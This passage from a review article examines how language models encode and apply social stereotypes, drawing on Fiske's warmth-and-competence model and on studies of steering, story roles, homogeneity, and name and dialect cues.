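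The researchers used software to sort the groups into four clusters. Doctors and teachers were rated as warm and competent, CEOs and lawyers as competent but cold, housekeepers and southerners as warm but less competent, and criminals and goths as neither warm nor competent. The model's ratings of admiration, envy, pity and contempt each peaked in the cluster where Fiske's model predicts. But the researchers chose the number of clusters in advance, so the result can't show that there are four natural kinds of group. They also took most of the groups from Fiske's own studies, which may be in the training corpora.

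### Changing warmth inside the model

Wu, Li and Xue then looked for these scores inside a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Such models contain thousands of attention heads, each of which weighs earlier tokens differently. For every head, the researchers fitted a simple formula to predict a group's score from the head's output. The best predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. With so many heads, the best one will predict well partly by luck. But the same formulas also separated warm words from cold ones and competent words from incompetent ones, so the correlations are unlikely to be pure coincidence.

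To check whether these heads affect what the model writes, the researchers shifted the heads' outputs along the direction they had found. The new output is *x* + α*w*, where *x* is the original output, *w* is the direction, and α sets the size and sign of the shift. They had the model write reviews of professors of different races and genders, and used a classifier to score how communal the language was, as a stand-in for warmth. Setting α to −30 lowered the average score by 17.10 points, and setting it to 30 raised the score by 29.17.

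The reported effect sizes of 1.5 and 3.8 standard deviations are very large by the standards of psychology, but they are calculated from the averages for the eight combinations of race and gender. They measure how consistently the push moved those averages, not how large its effect was relative to the ordinary variation between reviews.

The effects also differed by group, as these scores show.

| Professors in the reviews | α = −30 | No push | α = 30 |
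|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 36.43 | 61.25 | 90.83 |
| Black men | 43.33 | 63.33 | 76.77 |
| Hispanic men | 57.02 | 49.38 | 86.43 |
| Hispanic women | 30.89 | 56.31 | 81.76 |

Steering towards coldness made reviews of Hispanic men warmer. Steering towards warmth helped Black men least, so they went from the highest-scoring of the eight groups to the lowest. Steering changed how warmly the model wrote about every group but didn't make its treatment of them more equal. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was about 14 points without steering, 26 with steering towards coldness and 15 with steering towards warmth.

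Wu, Li and Xue presented the intervention mainly as evidence that the heads affect the output, and it is fairly good evidence for warmth. For competence, they gave only examples, such as an intern whose research talk becomes more or less confident. They didn't report whether steering harms the model's other abilities, which a developer would need to know before using it.

### Status and competition

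The regional study comes closest to testing whether models rate higher-status groups as more competent, as Fiske's theory says people do. Di and colleagues compared the models' ratings with official statistics for the 31 mainland regions. The table gives the average correlation across the six models.

| Regional statistic | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.81 | −0.33 |
| Disposable income per person | 0.68 | −0.31 |
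| Broadband users | 0.61 | −0.21 |

The models clearly rated people from economically stronger regions as more competent. Disposable income per person is probably the best measure of status here, because total GDP also depends on population, and populous regions are likely to appear in more text. The 0.81 correlation with total GDP may therefore partly reflect how well known a region is. The 0.68 correlation with disposable income per person is still strong, though it concerns actual income rather than how much prestige people think a region has.

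Wu, Li and Xue found a related difference inside their Llama model. The heads they selected for competence responded more strongly to group names, while those for warmth responded more strongly to descriptive words. They suggest that writers often mention a group's status together with its abilities, so a model learns competence as part of what the group is. This explanation would fit Fiske's account, but they didn't check it against a training corpus.

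The link between competition and low warmth is almost untested, because none of these studies measured whether a model treats a group as a rival for jobs, money or power. The slightly lower warmth of richer Chinese regions could reflect resentment or a cliché that city people are cold and country people are friendly. Fiske's model doesn't predict that high status by itself makes a group seem cold.

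Researchers could settle this by having models rate invented groups, described with and without a claim on other people's resources. The descriptions would need to avoid the vocabulary of Fiske's papers, or a model might just repeat the theory's predictions.

### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

Most of the prompts in these studies ask a model to report the stereotypes other people hold, which it could do without sharing them, just as a historian can list Victorian stereotypes about Irish immigrants without believing them. If a model answers that Americans see welfare recipients as cold and incompetent, it has described American opinion correctly. A close match with human data could therefore reflect knowledge rather than prejudice. Jeoung and colleagues wrote that encoding stereotypes isn't a problem in itself, but that harm may follow when people use the models.

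One reply to this objection is to ask models what they believe rather than what society believes. Nicolas and Caliskan repeated their study with a prompt that asked for characteristics "you believe" describe a group, and their conclusions stayed the same. In *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2025) updated the taxonomy, added GPT-4.5, and found that questions about personal and cultural stereotypes produced largely the same dimensions, although the frequency of some differed. These results weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a model that has learned mainly from what people write may have no separate opinion to report, and both questions could draw on the same associations.

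Asking a model whether it agrees with a stereotype is a somewhat better test. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (2024) used this test on two Chinese models, Ernie and Qwen. Qwen agreed more often than Ernie, including with negative stereotypes. But a low rate of agreement may only reflect post-training.

The most useful evidence comes from tasks that don't mention stereotypes. Nicolas and Caliskan report that a model's answers about a group predict what it writes in stories about that group's members. In its StereoTales project, the company Giskard found that every model it tested wrote stories containing associations that the same model classified as harmful when asked. The models also judged associations about social and economic position to be less harmful than people did, and these are where someone applying Fiske's theory would look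 first.

Di and colleagues tested the models' decisions as well as their ratings. They gave each model two candidates who differed only in their home region and asked it to choose one for something such as a university place, a job or a personal relationship. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region's candidate won every comparison and another's won none. Candidates from regions with a higher GDP tended to win the jobs, with an average correlation of 0.76.

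Nobody asked the model what society thinks, so these choices can't be accurate reports of that. They exaggerate the strength of the preference because the model had to pick someone, so a slight but consistent lean towards Shanghai would look the same as a strong one. An employer's software would often have other information about the candidates, which might outweigh their region.

The models' decisions also didn't always match their ratings. GLM-5.2 varied its ratings by region more than any other model but varied its choices the least. Its competence ratings followed GDP closely (0.84), but its choices about education hardly did (0.17). Claude Sonnet 5 rated regions the most evenly but was among the most uneven in its choices. The models differed only slightly in how uneven their choices were, so this ranking may not replicate. Still, a company that picked a model to screen applicants because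 it rated all regions alike could end up with one that discriminates more.

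## Subordinate roles and uniform characters in generated stories

Models also assign characters to social groups when they write fiction, even if the user doesn't mention any. A request for a story about a star student helping a struggling one usually produces two named characters, whose names suggest a gender and often a race. In 2023, Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 short stories from five models to find out which groups got which role.

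### A hundred prompts

The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Each wrote 1,000 stories for each of 100 prompts, which described 50 everyday situations at school, at work, and between partners, friends or siblings. No prompt specified anyone's race, gender or sexual orientation. Half the prompts contained a dominant and a subordinate character, such as a doctor and a patient in need, and the other half had no such difference in power. All five models are long out of date, so the results show what chatbots wrote in 2023.

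In the stories without a power difference, 71% to 84% of the characters were White, depending on the model and the setting. Middle Eastern and North African names appeared in the workplace stories at 22% of the rate expected from the group's share of the population. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) calls such underrepresentation erasure and distinguishes it from stereotyping, in which a model portrays a group but reduces it to a few generalisations.

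These prompts weren't entirely neutral, because the ones about school asked for a student who excels in a subject. A group that rarely appears in the resulting stories is therefore mostly missing from stories about success.

### Estimating race from first names

About 91% of the responses gave characters only a first name. To estimate race from these names, Shieh and colleagues used the registration records of 27 million Florida voters, who had reported their own race. In those records, 72.3% of people called Maria are Hispanic, so each Maria counted as 0.723 of a Hispanic character, and the researchers divided the remainder among the other groups. This gives reasonable totals over thousands of stories, but it can't establish the race of any one character. Florida has no separate categories for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so for them the researchers used the nationalities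 of people on Wikipedia.

The method works badly for small groups. Hardly any name in the stories was more than 10% Native American, but very few names could have been, because few Florida voters are Native American. Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, searched the 150,000 school stories for the words "Native American" instead. They found 47 stories, and more than three-quarters of these treated Native Americans as a historical topic that someone else was studying.

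### The subordination ratio

Shieh and colleagues compared the two roles with a subordination ratio:

*p*(group | subordinate role) / *p*(group | dominant role).

The ratio divides the group's share of all subordinate characters by its share of all dominant ones. If Hispanic women make up 9% of the struggling students in a set of stories and 3% of the star students, their ratio is 9/3, or 3. In 1,000 stories with one student of each kind, 90 Hispanic women would be struggling and 30 would be stars, so three-quarters of the Hispanic women would be in the subordinate role. A ratio of 1 means a group is equally common in both roles, and a ratio below 1 means it is more often dominant.

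In the school stories, White women had a median ratio of subordinate to dominant roles of 0.25 across the five models, or about four star students for every struggling one. In the work stories, female characters were more often subordinate, while White men had a median ratio of 0.69. The effect of gender on who got the dominant role therefore depended on the setting.

The table shows how often some common names appeared in the school stories. The percentages are the researchers' estimates of the share of people with each name who belong to the group.

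| Name | Group | Excels, no second role | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White (74.9%) | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | White (88.0%) | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | Hispanic (72.3%) | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | Hispanic (86.9%) | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | Black (73.4%) | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Amari | Black (86.4%) | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |
| Priya | Asian (68.2%) | 0 | 52 | 21 |
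| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African (71.2%) | 0 | 0 | 134 |

Vassel and colleagues report that in school stories written by five language models, Maria was the struggling student in about 93% of her appearances, while Sarah had that role in less than a quarter of hers. The models wrote 75,000 school stories with two roles, a star student and a struggling one, and roughly one in six had a struggling student called Maria. Amari and Priya are the exceptions, but PaLM 2 wrote all the stories in which either of them was the star. In the workplace stories, Priya was subordinate 490 times and never dominant.

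### Ratios above 1,000

Shieh and colleagues also calculated ratios using only names strongly linked to one group. They repeated the calculation with cut-offs from 1% to 100% and took the median, which was 1,308.6 for Hispanic men in Claude's school stories.

Such large ratios mostly reflect a very small denominator. Shieh and colleagues reported in a 2025 summary that Claude made Juan the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once, a ratio of 1,380. One more story with Juan as the star would have reduced the ratio to 690, and with no such stories it would have been undefined. The researchers handled zero counts with Laplace smoothing, which adds a small amount to the counts, so the result then depends partly on how much they add.

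The share of subordinate roles is much more stable than the ratio. Juan was the struggling student in 99.9% of these stories, and a second story with him as the star student would barely have changed that. The result is still extreme, but a ratio of 1,300 is not a hundred times worse than a ratio of 13, which already means that 93% of the characters are subordinate.

The number of times the ratio exceeded 1 is better evidence than its size. The ratio exceeded 1 in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting, race and gender for Asian, Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters, and in 1 of 30 for White characters. These two results aren't independent, because the groups' shares of each role must add up to 100%, so if White characters have a larger share of the starring roles, some other group must have a smaller share.

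### The word "American"

The wording of the prompts is a more serious difficulty. In the examples that Shieh and colleagues quote, "American" describes the star student, the doctor or the experienced software developer, but not the person who needs help, which could suggest that this person is a foreigner. Many of the stories read that way. In one, Maria has recently moved from Mexico, in another Ahmed comes from Cairo, and in a third Priya has to adjust to American work culture.

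The wording is unlikely to explain everything. Jamal is a fairly common name among Black Americans, and characters named Jamal were struggling five times as often as they were stars. Also, if the word "American" makes a model more likely to write about John than about Maria, the model associates being American with being White. But that association differs from one between Hispanic people and low ability, and the study can't separate the two.

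*Once Upon a Bias* (2026) uses a more controlled design for bedtime stories. Its prompt has three blanks, for the narrator, the child's gender and the family's country of origin, so researchers can change one and keep the others fixed. With the same approach, a researcher could describe both students as American, or only the struggling one, and count again how many characters are named Maria.

### Roles and traits

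Most of the quoted stories portray their subordinate characters sympathetically. Claude wrote one in which John patiently tutors Maria in Spanish, her native language. In another, Sara, a social worker, finds food and a payment plan for Jamal, an unemployed father of three, who is amazed by her persistence. In a story by PaLM 2, Priya learns quickly and is grateful to John.

These characters resemble a paternalistic stereotype because they are likeable but can't manage without help. However, the prompt required someone to need help, so the 5,939 struggling Sarahs may be just as grateful. The counts show that the models gave the roles to different groups. To show that the models also gave different traits to people in the same role, researchers would have to compare a struggling Sarah with a struggling Maria. The quoted stories don't allow that comparison, and Vassel and colleagues deliberately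 picked the most harmful ones they could find.

The counts are relevant to the social pattern Fiske describes. In the 2002 surveys, people inferred a group's traits from its position. Here the prompt gave the position and the models chose the group, so they had evidently learned which groups writers tend to put in that position. A model could learn this from biased fiction or from accurate newspaper reports about unequal schools.

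### Measuring how alike the characters are

Psychologists have found that people tend to see subordinate groups as more uniform than dominant ones. One reason, according to Fiske's theory, is that powerful people don't look closely enough at their subordinates to tell them apart. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested whether GPT-3.5 had a similar homogeneity bias in the stories it wrote about members of these groups.

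They asked for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. There were 13 formats, such as biographies, horror stories and social media profiles, and the model wrote 500 texts for each combination of format and group, or 52,000 in total. The researchers then followed four steps:

1. Convert each text into a list of numbers with BERT.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of texts that came from the same prompt. With 500 texts, there are 124,750 pairs.
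3. Rescale the similarities so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Compare the groups' averages, allowing for the fact that some formats produce more similar texts than others.

Two stories about African American men illustrate a high score. Both begin "In a world divided by prejudice" and end with the hero inspiring others to embrace unity.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in similarity (standard deviations) |
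|---|---|---|
| African Americans | White Americans | 0.33 |
| Asian Americans | White Americans | 0.31 |
| Hispanic Americans | White Americans | 0.18 |
| Women | Men | 0.037 |

The differences by race are modest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the figure is about 51%. The gender difference also wasn't consistent across racial groups. Texts about White women were no more alike than texts about White men in the main analysis, and the direction of that difference changed with the software used to measure similarity.

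Lee and colleagues reported tiny margins of error, which make the results look more certain than they are. They analysed almost 13 million pairs of texts, but the pairs aren't independent, because each text belongs to 499 of them. It is more reassuring that all seven ways of measuring similarity gave the same result for race. The bias may still be fragile, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter it considerably.

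GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the character wasn't White, which partly explains the gap between White and other Americans. But the gap remained when Lee and colleagues looked only at texts about hardship, or only at the other texts.

The phrase "White American" may also affect the measured gap, since writers often leave a White person's race unstated. Lee and colleagues argue that naming it should bring up a narrower range of examples, in which case the true gap is larger than the one they found. But a model that has seen the phrase less often may also have no stock story to go with it, and so produce more varied texts. Using names instead of labels would help settle this. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) found that names tended to produce more realistic portrayals of Black men and women than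 explicit labels did. It also found that model answers were less varied than human ones for every group it studied. Homogeneity bias is the further tendency to flatten some groups more than others.

### Do powerful groups really vary more?

If a model describes a dominant group as more varied, that description might reflect a real difference. Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002), in *Effects of Power on Perceived and Objective Group Variability*, tested whether power makes people behave less alike. They brought 80 students to the laboratory in groups of eight and randomly made four in each group "judges" and four "workers". The workers expected to earn $6 to $10, depending on how creative the judges thought they were, while the judges got a fixed $8. Each group then discussed where to put a toxic waste facility, and each student briefly described themselves on camera.

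In a second study, 78 other students watched the recordings and rated each person on traits such as "stubborn" and "creative". Only some of the observers knew which group had power. The table shows the average gap, on a nine-point scale, between the highest and lowest ratings an observer gave within a group of four.

| Observers | Judges (high power) | Workers (low power) |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about the power difference | 3.10 | 2.74 |
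| Did not know | 3.35 | 2.83 |

Observers who knew nothing about the power difference still saw more variety among the judges, so the judges must have acted differently from the workers. The judges talked about themselves for longer (35 seconds on average, compared with 30) and mentioned more traits and interests, although these differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Guinote and colleagues suggest that power frees people from other people's expectations.

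The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of participants. The analysis compared ten sessions, and the main difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). When observers were asked directly how similar the members of each group were, their answers did not differ significantly between groups.

In Guinote and colleagues' first study, the judges rated the workers as no more alike than their own group. Only the workers saw a difference, and they thought the judges were more varied. Fiske's theory doesn't predict this result, which is evidence against the idea that powerful people's inattention creates the impression of uniformity, at least over a single session.

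If powerful people do behave more variably, accurate biographies and news reports will show it, and a model could learn homogeneity bias from unprejudiced text. But the students became judges by chance, so the variety came from their position rather than the kind of people they were. In GPT-3.5's stories, however, variety differed by the characters' race. A prompt for "an African American man" doesn't specify whether he is a surgeon or a cleaner, and on Guinote and colleagues' account a surgeon should have plenty of room to be unusual. A useful experiment would state each character's job and test whether the racial gap shrinks.

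Lee and colleagues offer two other explanations. The training text may contain fewer examples of subordinate groups, or it may keep repeating the same stereotyped traits. They cite Fiske's 1993 theory for the second explanation. They present both explanations as speculation, and testing either would mean training two models on corpora that differ only in the proposed cause.

### Flattering descriptions

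Similarity scores don't show what the stories have in common. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) looked for the words that make descriptions of a group distinctive. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself", and collected 2,700 descriptions of people from 15 combinations of race and gender.

For a combination such as Black women, "Marked Personas" compared how often each word appeared in descriptions of that group with how often it appeared in descriptions of White people, and then of men. It kept only the words that were significantly more common for the group in both comparisons. The title comes from linguistics, where a "marked" group is one that writers tend to mention because readers wouldn't assume it.

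| Group | Some of the distinctive words |
|---|---|
| Black women | strength, resilience, beautiful, crown, braids |
| Asian women | petite, delicate, silky, golden, almond-shaped |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, modest, flowing, headscarf |
| Latina women | vibrant, curvaceous, rhythm, indigenous |
| White people | blue, blonde, fair, freckles |
| Men | beard, jawline, muscular, sports, jeans |

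Standard sentiment software rated none of the distinctive words as negative, but Cheng and colleagues argue that many of them are harmful because they reduce people to a type. "Petite" and "delicate" repeat an old Western image of Asian women as exotic and submissive. Descriptions of several non-White groups repeatedly mentioned culture and heritage, as though those were the main facts about a person.

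These results call for some caution because the method finds every difference, including harmless ones, such as Black women mentioning braids or Middle Eastern people being more likely to mention a headscarf. The prompts also emphasise race and gender by asking someone to describe herself as an Asian woman. But "delicate" and "resilience" aren't facts about hair or clothing. Cheng and colleagues also found the pattern in stories, where "martial arts" was distinctive of Asian characters and phrases such as "worked hard" were distinctive of non-White groups, especially women.

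The researchers also compared the descriptions with ones Black and White Americans wrote from the same prompt. The models used more words from lists of racial stereotypes than people did, but only flattering or neutral ones, such as "tall" and "athletic". They never used "violent" or "lazy", which are on the same lists. The comparison is hard to interpret because GPT-3.5 used more words from the list of stereotypes about Black people when it described White people than when it described Black people.

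Post-training may cause these flattering stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues note that in OpenAI's published guidelines for the people who rated its models' answers, the closest item to stereotyping was whether an answer denigrates a protected class. A rater following that guideline would mark down an insult but would have no reason to mark down a story that describes a Black woman as resilient or an Asian woman as delicate.

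The stereotype of the strong Black woman can work like one of Hill Collins's controlling images, because it implies that a woman who can endure anything doesn't need better pay or housing. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links this ideal to psychological distress among Black women. Their method also suits Hill Collins's argument better than most, because it identifies words about Black women in particular.

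Hill Collins explained who benefited from each image, but a list of words can't show that anyone benefits from GPT-4's descriptions, or that readers conclude from them that Black women need no help. "Resilience" can be a fair tribute to a person who has overcome something, but it becomes a stock image when generated text attributes it to most Black women and hardly any White men.

### What newer models write

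Studies of newer models have mostly used other designs, so they can't show whether those models would still make Maria the struggling student. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026), for example, compared 450,000 completions about gender from 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Topics involving sexual violence and physical threats became less common, while subtler misrepresentations changed unevenly. For GPT-5, the topics also depended on whether the researchers supplied instructions about the context, so a test without such instructions may overstate the bias that users of a finished product see.

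*Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes an earlier study by Gillespie in which leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI often left a character's gender unstated in an ambiguous story. Omitting gender would lower a model's gender bias score, but the method used by Shieh and colleagues would still infer race from the characters' names.

*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) examined about 150,000 children's stories by OpenAI and DeepSeek models. It found less gender bias when the prompt included a stereotypical trait, whether masculine or feminine, than when the prompt was neutral. The study measured bias by the balance of male and female words, which shows how often each gender appears but not who is in charge. The result still supports Shieh and colleagues' decision to use open-ended prompts, because the imbalance was greatest when the user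 specified least.

*StereoTales* (2026), the multilingual test behind Giskard's finding about harmful associations, takes the opposite approach. Its prompt states who the main character is and then asks the model to give further details, such as education, housing and immigration status. Researchers can then see which details a model tends to give to which characters. But few users ask for a list of demographic facts, and the request itself may encourage stereotypes.

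The most recent evidence on whether models portray some groups as more uniform than others comes from images. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared how similar images were within each racial group with how similar they were to images of other groups. In all three generators it tested, including Google's Imagen 4 Fast, images that software classified as Black were more alike than those of any other group. However, software that compares faces may be worse at telling dark-skinned faces apart, which would produce the same result even if the images were equally varied.

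Two other papers raise doubts about how researchers measure similarity in text. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that a similarity score means little without a baseline. Lee and colleagues used texts about White Americans as a baseline, but had no human-written texts to show how similar such short pieces normally are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that the lists of numbers that models such as BERT use to represent a text capture only part of what it is about and almost nothing of its form. It also found that from 2024 to 2026, each company's models became more like themselves but not more like other companies' models. If a model's stories become more repetitive for every group, homogeneity bias could grow or disappear, depending on whether White characters had more variety to lose.

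### Does praise refute the paternalistic pattern?

Some findings seem to contradict the idea that models portray subordinate groups unfavourably. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) scored how positive generated texts were when the prompt named a race. Texts about Black people had the highest median score in Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.21), GPT-4o mini (0.14) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.18). Texts about White people had the lowest in GPT-4o mini (0.08) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.10). In GPT-4o mini and Command R+, texts about women were more positive than texts about men.

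This is good evidence against a simple claim of hostility. It is much weaker evidence against paternalism, because a paternalistic stereotype is partly a compliment. Sentiment software adds up pleasant words regardless of what they praise. The story in which Sara rescues Jamal's family would probably get a high score, since it is full of help and gratitude.

Fiske's theory is testable because her definition of paternalism doesn't cover all praise. Praise for kindness or gratitude fits a paternalistic stereotype, while praise for ability contradicts it. If every insult counted as contempt and every compliment as paternalism, no description could count against the theory. By Fiske's definition, the descriptions of Black women in *Marked Personas* aren't paternalistic. "Strength" and "powerful" suggest someone who can act, so they fit a controlling image better than Fiske's category.

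Even praise for a group's ability may not mean that the group is treated as equal. GPT-3.5 used "independent" distinctively for women, and "leader" and "powerful" distinctively for Black people. Cheng and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation, where mentioning a quality implies that it is worth mentioning. Someone who introduces only his female colleagues as competent suggests that he didn't expect them to be. This reading is plausible, but taken too far it would make every compliment suspicious, and a model that never called a woman independent would not be much of an improvement.

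Models can also treat a group differently from how they describe it. *VIGNETTE* (2025), which tested models that interpret pictures as well as text, found that dominant groups did well across its tasks, while marginalised groups often did well in one and badly in another. But people described as Mexican or African scored highly throughout, and old people scored low throughout, with no sign of the affection that Fiske's surveys would predict.

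A fair test of paternalism in stories would therefore score warmth and competence separately and record who solves the problem. It would compare characters in the same role, such as a struggling Maria with a struggling Sarah, or a Black doctor with a White one. If the Black doctors are as skilled as the White doctors, and appear as often when the prompt doesn't mention race, the praise for them probably isn't paternalistic.

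## Trait judgments from names and dialect

People also use language models to judge other people's writing. Researchers use them to label posts as angry or polite, and companies use similar software to screen job applications. These texts seldom state the writer's race, but a first name or dialect can suggest it.

Indirect cues such as names and dialect help to show whether a model applies a stereotype or can merely describe it. If its judgment of an introduction changes when only the writer's name changes from Scott to Darnell, it is applying a group association to a person, although nobody mentioned a group. Post-training is also more likely to have covered questions that name a race than questions that only hint at one.

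### The same introduction under different names

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports more than 4 million judgments from 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the judgments were about short introductions in which a person gives a name and adds something like "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg made copies of the introductions that differed only in the name, using 40 names each for Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people.

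The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether he or she was aggressive, with instructions to say yes if this was more likely than not. The gap in the table is the percentage of yes answers for a minority group's names minus the percentage for White names, averaged across the models.

| Names | Trait | Average gap (percentage points) | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
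|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Aggressive | +1.2 | 18 | 1 |
| Black | Warm | −2.3 | 18 | 0 |
| Black | Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 | 7 |
| Asian | Intelligent | +4.3 | 17 | 4 |
| Asian | Confident | −3.6 | 18 | 3 |
| Asian | Sociable | −4.0 | 18 | 1 |
| Arab | Intelligent | +3.8 | 17 | 2 |
| Arab | Warm | −2.4 | 16 | 0 |
| Hispanic | Intelligent | +3.6 | 17 | 1 |
| Hispanic | Poor | +2.2 | 18 | 1 |

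Most of these gaps are small. In 1,000 introductions, the average model would call 12 more people aggressive if they had Black names instead of White ones. After a correction for the number of tests, the gap was statistically significant in only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group (about 4%). But a name changes a yes-or-no answer only in borderline cases, so the method can miss smaller shifts in the model's estimate.

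Törnberg relies more on the agreement between models. If each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, 18 or more of the 19 models would agree on the direction only about once in 13,000 tries. But the models aren't independent, because they learned from similar text and judged the same names. An odd feature of the name lists could affect all of them in the same way.

### How the profiles fit Fiske's model

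The profile for Asian names comes closest to a stereotype that Fiske and colleagues recorded. Their respondents rated Asians as competent but cold, and most of the models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less sociable and less warm. However, the ratings for confidence were lower, and confidence is part of competence in Fiske's theory. The rating for "competent" itself was also lower in 16 models. Törnberg compares this profile to the "bamboo ceiling", the barrier that keeps Asian Americans out of senior positions, because the models also rated people with Asian names as less likely to be leaders. A single competence score would hide the difference between the intelligence and confidence ratings, which is a reason to measure ability and assertiveness separately, as later versions of the theory do.

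Models rated people with Arab names as more intelligent and ambitious, and less warm, which resembles an envious stereotype. But 18 models rated them as less angry, the opposite of a familiar stereotype.

The results for Black names don't fit any of Fiske's four types well. The models rated people with these names as less ambitious, less confident, more aggressive and less warm, but also as more nurturing (17 models) and more sociable (16 models), two traits that normally go with warmth. The warmth results are especially uncertain because the gap for "warm" wasn't significant in any single model for any of the four groups.

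Hispanic names are the clearest problem for Fiske's theory. Almost all the models rated people with these names as more likely to be poor, so the theory predicts lower competence ratings. Instead, 17 models rated them as more intelligent and 17 as more analytical. The models seem to have associated the names with low status but not with the low competence that people usually attribute to low-status groups. Post-training might have taught the models to rate minorities' intelligence favorably, but Törnberg didn't test base models, so this is a guess.

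The models also rated all four minority groups as less self-disciplined, including Asians, whom Americans often stereotype as hard-working. Every group was compared with white names, so if those particular names suggested an unusually disciplined person, all four groups would appear less disciplined.

### What else a name can signal

Names also suggest age. Törnberg's list for Black women includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which many readers would associate with someone born in the early 20th century. In Fiske's surveys, people saw the elderly as warm but incompetent, so a model that associated these names with old women might well rate them as more nurturing and less ambitious. Törnberg didn't match the lists by age, so age could account for part of the profile, though it can't easily explain why the models rated people with Black names as more aggressive.

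Some names are also poor signals of the group they are meant to represent. Törnberg chose the names with software that measured how close each one was to phrases such as "Arab person", and the Arab list includes Rajesh, an Indian name, and Alain, a French one. Such errors would probably make the gaps smaller.

A name can also suggest class, because parents with different incomes and educations tend to choose different names. A model might associate the name Shaniqua with a poor neighbourhood as much as with being Black. The distinction makes little difference to a woman with that name if the model rates her lower either way. But it matters for explaining the rating, because poor Black people and poor White people fell into the same cluster in the 2002 surveys. To separate race from class, a researcher could add White names that suggest poverty and Black names that suggest wealth.

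### One message in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used dialect instead of names as an indirect cue. The study adapted a method in which people hear the same message in two accents and judge the speakers. It paired 2,019 tweets in African American Language, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", with translations into standard American English. Tests with tweets that didn't have matching meanings gave similar results.

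The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to each trait. For a pair of tweets with the same meaning, the association is

log [*p*(trait | African American Language) / *p*(trait | standard English)],

averaged over all the pairs. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after the first version and 0.01 after the second, the natural logarithm is about 0.69. A score of zero means that the dialect made no difference.

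Hofmann and colleagues took the traits from Katz and Braly's 1933 checklist and the later Princeton studies, so they could compare the models with nearly 80 years of human answers. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five traits most strongly associated with African American Language included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among Princeton students' five most common choices for Black Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models also associated the dialect with "rude" and "aggressive", so this looks like a contemptuous stereotype, low on both competence and warmth.

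The models agreed most with the answers from 1933 and hardly more than chance with those from 2012, so Hofmann and colleagues call the stereotypes archaic. Part of this match may reflect how negative the models' traits were. The students of the 1930s gave the most negative answers, so almost any list of negative traits would match their answers better than recent ones. The models also left out the old stereotype's positive traits, such as "musical" and "religious".

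When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's strongest associations with the group were all positive, including "brilliant", while their strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues call the direct answers overt stereotypes and the associations with dialect covert ones.

To check whether models are biased against any text that departs from standard English, Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text containing random errors. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could explain the results. But dialect also suggests class and informality as well as race, so the objection about names applies here too.

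### A larger effect on competence than on warmth

Törnberg's second experiment found that dialect affects newer models' judgments far more than names do. The models judged 15 introductions and 20 irritated messages, each written in both dialects. On average, they were 77 percentage points less likely to rate an introduction as professional in tone when it was in African American Language. They were also 69 points less likely to rate its writer as sounding educated and 18 points less likely to rate the writer as intelligent. They were 15 points more likely to rate the irritated messages as angry when those were in African American Language.

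The largest of these gaps are the hardest to interpret, because professional tone is partly a matter of style and many speakers of African American Language would themselves write to an employer in standard English. Questions about the writer's life are better evidence of a stereotype. Llama 4 Maverick, an extreme case, classified the writer as having been in prison for 22% of the versions in African American Language and none of the standard versions. For drug use, the figures were 27% and 0.4%.

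In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for Fiske's two dimensions, warmth and competence, inside three small open-weight models. They had each model write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", then fitted a simple formula to predict those traits from the model's internal calculations. When they applied the formula to real texts, those in African American Language scored much lower on competence and slightly lower on warmth than matched texts in standard English.

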